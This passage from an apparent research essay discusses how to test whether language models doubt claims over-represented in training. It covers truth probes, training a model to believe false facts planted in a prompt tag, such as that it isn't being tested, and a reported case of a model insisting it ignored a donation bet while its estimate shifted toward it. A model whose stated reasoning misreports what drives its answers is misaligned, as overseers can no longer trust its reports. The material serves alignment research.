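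Next, one copy of the model gets doubt training that covers only some kinds of skew, such as copying. A second copy gets the same amount of ordinary finetuning, so that the experimenter doesn't mistake forgetting for doubt. The test uses a kind of skew that the doubt training left out. Its 100 claims were equally common in the planted text, and the second copy asserts them with about equal confidence. The model learned all of them through repetition, but 50 are false and 50 are true. The questions contain no warning or document, and some are practical tasks that depend on the claim, as in tests of belief depth. A belief counts as revised if the second copy still holds it and the first does not.

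The score is

share of false beliefs revised − share of true beliefs revised

| Model | False beliefs revised | True beliefs revised | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Distrusts anything common | 40 of 50 | 40 of 50 | 0.8 − 0.8 = 0 |
| Distrusts mainly the skewed claims | 40 of 50 | 5 of 50 | 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7 |

With 50 beliefs of each kind, the margin of error is about 0.14 around the score of 0.7 and 0.16 around the score of 0, assuming the beliefs are independent. So a score of 0.1 could easily be due to chance.

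The size of each revision should also follow the size of the skew. If the text over-represents a claim by a factor of *k*, and the model's odds have risen by the same factor, the right correction is to divide the odds by *k*. The experimenter can fit the line

ln(odds before) − ln(odds after) = slope × ln k + constant

and an ideal slope is 1. Suppose three skewed claims have *k* = 4, 16 and 64 and start at odds of 4, 16 and 64 to 1. Each has a well-founded partner that starts at the same odds, and the slope for the partners uses the same values of *k*.

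| What the model does | New odds, skewed claims | New odds, well-founded claims | Slopes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Corrects for the skew | 1, 1, 1 | 4, 16, 64 | 1 and 0 |
| Halves all odds | 2, 8, 32 | 2, 8, 32 | 0 and 0 |
| Takes the square root of all odds | 2, 4, 8 | 2, 4, 8 | 0.5 and 0.5 |

The last model only hedges, and it hedges more on beliefs it holds more strongly. Tested only on the skewed claims, it would seem half right, so this check also needs the well-founded claims. Errors in measuring the model's beliefs make the slope less precise but don't bias it, because the experimenter knows *k* exactly. Such errors do bias a Martingale Score.

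If the experimenter also asks the model which of its beliefs it doubts, she needs to ask the same question of a model trained on data with the opposite skew, as in the cross-prediction control. The two models should name different beliefs. Even a model that passed every part of this test would have shown doubt only about claims it learned late in training, not about those from pretraining.

### What truth probes measure

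A model could also learn to express doubt while still representing the claim as true internally. Researchers look for this with truth probes, like the one Slocum and colleagues applied to implanted claims. They usually report a probe's AUROC, the chance that it ranks a random true statement above a random false one. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 0 means the probe ranks every false statement above every true one.

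Probes pick up more than wording. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) compared published probes with classifiers that saw only the words of each statement. After training on statements about which of two numbers is larger or smaller, the probes scored 0.97 on Spanish translations, while the word-only classifiers scored 0.49. But a probe trained only on "larger than" statements scored 0.07 on "smaller than" statements in a 13-billion-parameter model and 0.55 in a 70-billion-parameter one. According to *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026), probes on early layers can be nearly perfect on plain statements but reverse true and false on negated ones. Probes on middle layers don't have this problem.

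For frequency bias, the main worry is that a probe detects how likely a statement is instead of whether it is true. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) tested this by showing Llama 3.3 70B examples that rewarded wrong answers, until a wrong answer became more likely than the right one. In a second test, the wrong answer followed a formatting instruction and the right answer did not. In a third, both answers came after a prompt to play someone with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther. The table gives the AUROC of four probes.

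| How researchers trained the probe | Wrong answer likelier | Wrong answer obeys instruction | False persona |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| On simple facts, in chat format | 1.000 | 0.105 | 0.885 |
| On honest and dishonest instructions | 0.399 | 0.170 | 0.438 |
| On answers to "Did you lie?" | 1.000 | 0.141 | 0.328 |
| On facts, including cases where instructions demand a falsehood | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.976 |

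The last probe, von Klinski and colleagues' own, did well because its training examples separated truth from both likelihood and obedience. They expect that other confounding factors remain. The results in the first column are encouraging, but the prompt made the wrong answers in that test likely, so a probe could pass it and still mistake a claim for true because the claim was common in pretraining.

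In *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) added typos to true and false statements, translated them, or put them in the word order of Yoda from *Star Wars*. The less the statements resembled ordinary training text, the worse probes separated true from false, even when the researchers trained new probes on the altered statements. Probes may therefore work best on familiar text, so the planted claims in the proposed test should match in wording as well as in number.

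Models may also have no single internal signal for truth. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) found that probes trained on one kind of truth, such as logical or empirical truth, transferred well to other kinds but scored only about 0.55 on answers a model had changed to please a user. A probe trained on all the kinds did well on each. But when the researchers pushed the model's activity along a direction shared by all the kinds, its answers got slightly worse, so the model may not use that direction when it answers. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) reports that a probe can fail even when the truth is still recoverable from the activations. If a probe fails to detect doubt, that would therefore be weak evidence that the model has none.

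Probes are still useful for catching a model that is only playing a skeptic. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) finetuned Llama 3.3 70B to speak as historical figures. The model took on the characters almost perfectly, but the probe scores of falsehoods the characters would have believed rose by only 0.05, on a scale where 0 is the average false statement and 1 is the average true one. When challenged, the model defended these falsehoods 14.2% of the time. If doubt training changes a model's wording but neither of these measures, it has probably only taught the model to play a role.

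### Reading falsity inside a model

Sutradhar and Roger used another kind of internal reading in their November 2026 study of whether a model can believe any false fact in its prompt. Researchers who audit AI systems sometimes need a model to believe something false, such as that it isn't being tested, but SDF requires new training for each set of claims. Sutradhar and Roger wanted one model that would believe whatever appeared inside a special tag in its system prompt.

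Language models invented about 10,000 false facts and wrote hundreds of documents that treated each one as true. Qwen3-8B was then trained to predict each document after reading its fact in a tag. Some documents had true facts in the tag, so that the model would not learn to treat the tag as a sign of falsehood.

The main measure, the belief rate, is the share of responses that act on the fact without citing the prompt as its source in either the answer or the reasoning. On simple questions about facts absent from training, the rate rose from 9% in the original model to 65% after training on 100 facts and 86% after 10,000. A larger model, Qwen3.6-27B, acted on about 90% of the facts, but its belief rate was at most 20%. It may have been following the tag as an instruction.

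Since behavior can't separate belief from obedience, the researchers also looked for signs that the model registered the fact as false. They used the Jacobian lens, a refinement of the logit lens that uses a fitted linear map to translate activity at a middle layer into the words it points toward. They counted how many of the top ten words were terms such as "false", "wrong" or "mistaken", in English or Chinese. These are the average counts at the point where the model has just read the fact:

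| Model | Fact in the tag | Falsity words in the top ten |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original | False | 0.534 |
| Original | True | 0.007 |
| SDF | The false fact it was trained on | 0.006 |
| SDF | Other false facts | 0.324 |
| Trained to believe the tag | False | 0.013 |
| Trained to believe the tag | True | 0.010 |

By this measure, the new model treated false facts in the tag like true ones. Lenses fitted separately to each trained model gave the same result, which suggests it did not arise because training had altered the network too much for the original lens to work. But training also weakened the signal outside the tag. For well-known falsehoods placed in the system prompt without the tag, the count fell from 1.74 to about 0.3. The training may therefore have partly suppressed the signal instead of changing what the model believed.

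The researchers then added reinforcement learning, which rewarded the model when it acted on the fact and never mentioned the tag, even in its reasoning. The belief rate rose further and matched SDF on some tests. When a user objected twice, the model kept the false fact in 55% of conversations, compared with 47% before this stage and 0.6% for the original model. After reinforcement learning, but not before, facts with more falsity words in the readout were less likely to survive the objections.

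Sutradhar and Roger warn that this last stage makes their results harder to trust. They had trained the model directly against their main measure of belief, so it could have learned to stop mentioning the tag without believing the fact any more strongly. In early audit experiments, putting a fact in the tag also had no clear advantage over putting it in an ordinary prompt.

A model rewarded for doubting copied claims might learn only to produce whatever the scorer counts as doubt. Developers should therefore keep at least one measure, such as an internal readout or a test for one kind of skew, out of training.

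The study also found that SDF models assigned an average probability of 34% to the existence of invented things, such as an "Ondari River", compared with 1% for the original model. Planting text can thus make a model more credulous in general, which is another reason to give both copies in the proposed test the same planted text.

### Does written doubt cause the revision?

A reasoning model might write that a claim is probably over-represented in its training data and then lower its confidence. Something other than the stated reason could have caused the drop, so the written reasoning alone doesn't show that the model doubts its prior.

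Models can say they have set a bias aside when they haven't. *Value Leakage* (Betley, Treutlein and colleagues, 2026) asked models how many spots all living giraffes have in total. The prompt added that the user would donate to a good cause if the estimate fell on one side of a threshold and to a bad cause otherwise. In one case, the good cause would receive the donation if Claude Opus 4.6 estimated 40 million or fewer. According to a summary of its reasoning, the model decided to ignore the bet, then lowered its estimate from 54 million to 48, 41 and finally 36 million, while insisting that it was being honest. Moving the good cause to the other side of the threshold showed that the bet affected the models' estimates.

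Similar reasoning can also accompany opposite answers. *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* found 71 cases in which a model accepted a document's false claim under one prompt and rejected it under another. The two pieces of reasoning had an average similarity of 0.78, compared with 0.82 when the answers agreed and 0.14 for texts about unrelated questions. In one case, both responses described Tsutomu Seki as an astronomer, comet discoverer and guitar teacher, but only one accepted that he was a politician. The reasoning is similar partly because much of it just lists facts about the subject, which needn't change with the answer.

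Experiments that interfere with a model's written reasoning give better evidence of whether that reasoning causes the answer. In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026), removing the written reasoning changed the answer at most 20% of the time in 18 of 20 combinations of model and dataset. Written steps matter more when a model needs them. In *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026) gave Qwen3-4B chains of made-up facts to follow. At the point where the model wrote an intermediate step, they replaced its internal activity with activity from a run in which that step had a different result. The final answer changed to the one implied by the different result 76.9% of the time, compared with 11.3% when they made the replacement at a random place.

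Editing the written step instead changed the answer 88.2% of the time, so tests that only edit text may overstate how much a model's answers depend on its reasoning. A smaller model's answers depended much less on its written steps as the problems got longer.

Researchers could test stated doubt with both methods, by changing a sentence such as "these reports all copy one source" to "these reports are independent", or by replacing the activity behind it, and seeing whether the model's confidence recovers. If it doesn't, the sentence probably didn't cause the drop in confidence. But a recovery after a text edit would show only that the model responds to such a sentence when it reads one. A lack of stated doubt shouldn't count against a model, since it might discount a claim without writing anything about it.

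### Models whose training data are secret

Companies that keep their training data secret usually keep their models' activations secret too, and often show only a summary of the models' reasoning. Outsiders can still compare answers to paired prompts, as Betley and colleagues did. They can also apply the two-sided score to natural beliefs, using 50 popular misconceptions and 50 popular truths.

The two sets should have similar exposure in the training data, which outsiders have to estimate. They can use Wikipedia page views, although these measure a subject's fame rather than how often a particular claim about it appeared. They can also use perplexity, which measures how improbable a text is under a model. Haller and colleagues found that perplexity in OLMo models correlated strongly with how often a statement's word sequences occurred in the training data. Many commercial services don't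 provide the probabilities needed to calculate perplexity, so outsiders may have to use an open model's perplexity instead.

A low score on such a test would show that the model couldn't tell popular errors from popular truths. A high score would prove much less, because the model may have read the corrections, as with TruthfulQA. To reduce this problem, researchers could search open corpora for common errors that nobody has pointed out in writing, and test the model before publishing what they find.

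If a company lets customers finetune its models, outsiders could also plant skewed claims and run part of the proposed test. But only the developer, or outside auditors it gave access to, could add text to the model's pretraining or check whether its earlier training had included similar exercises.
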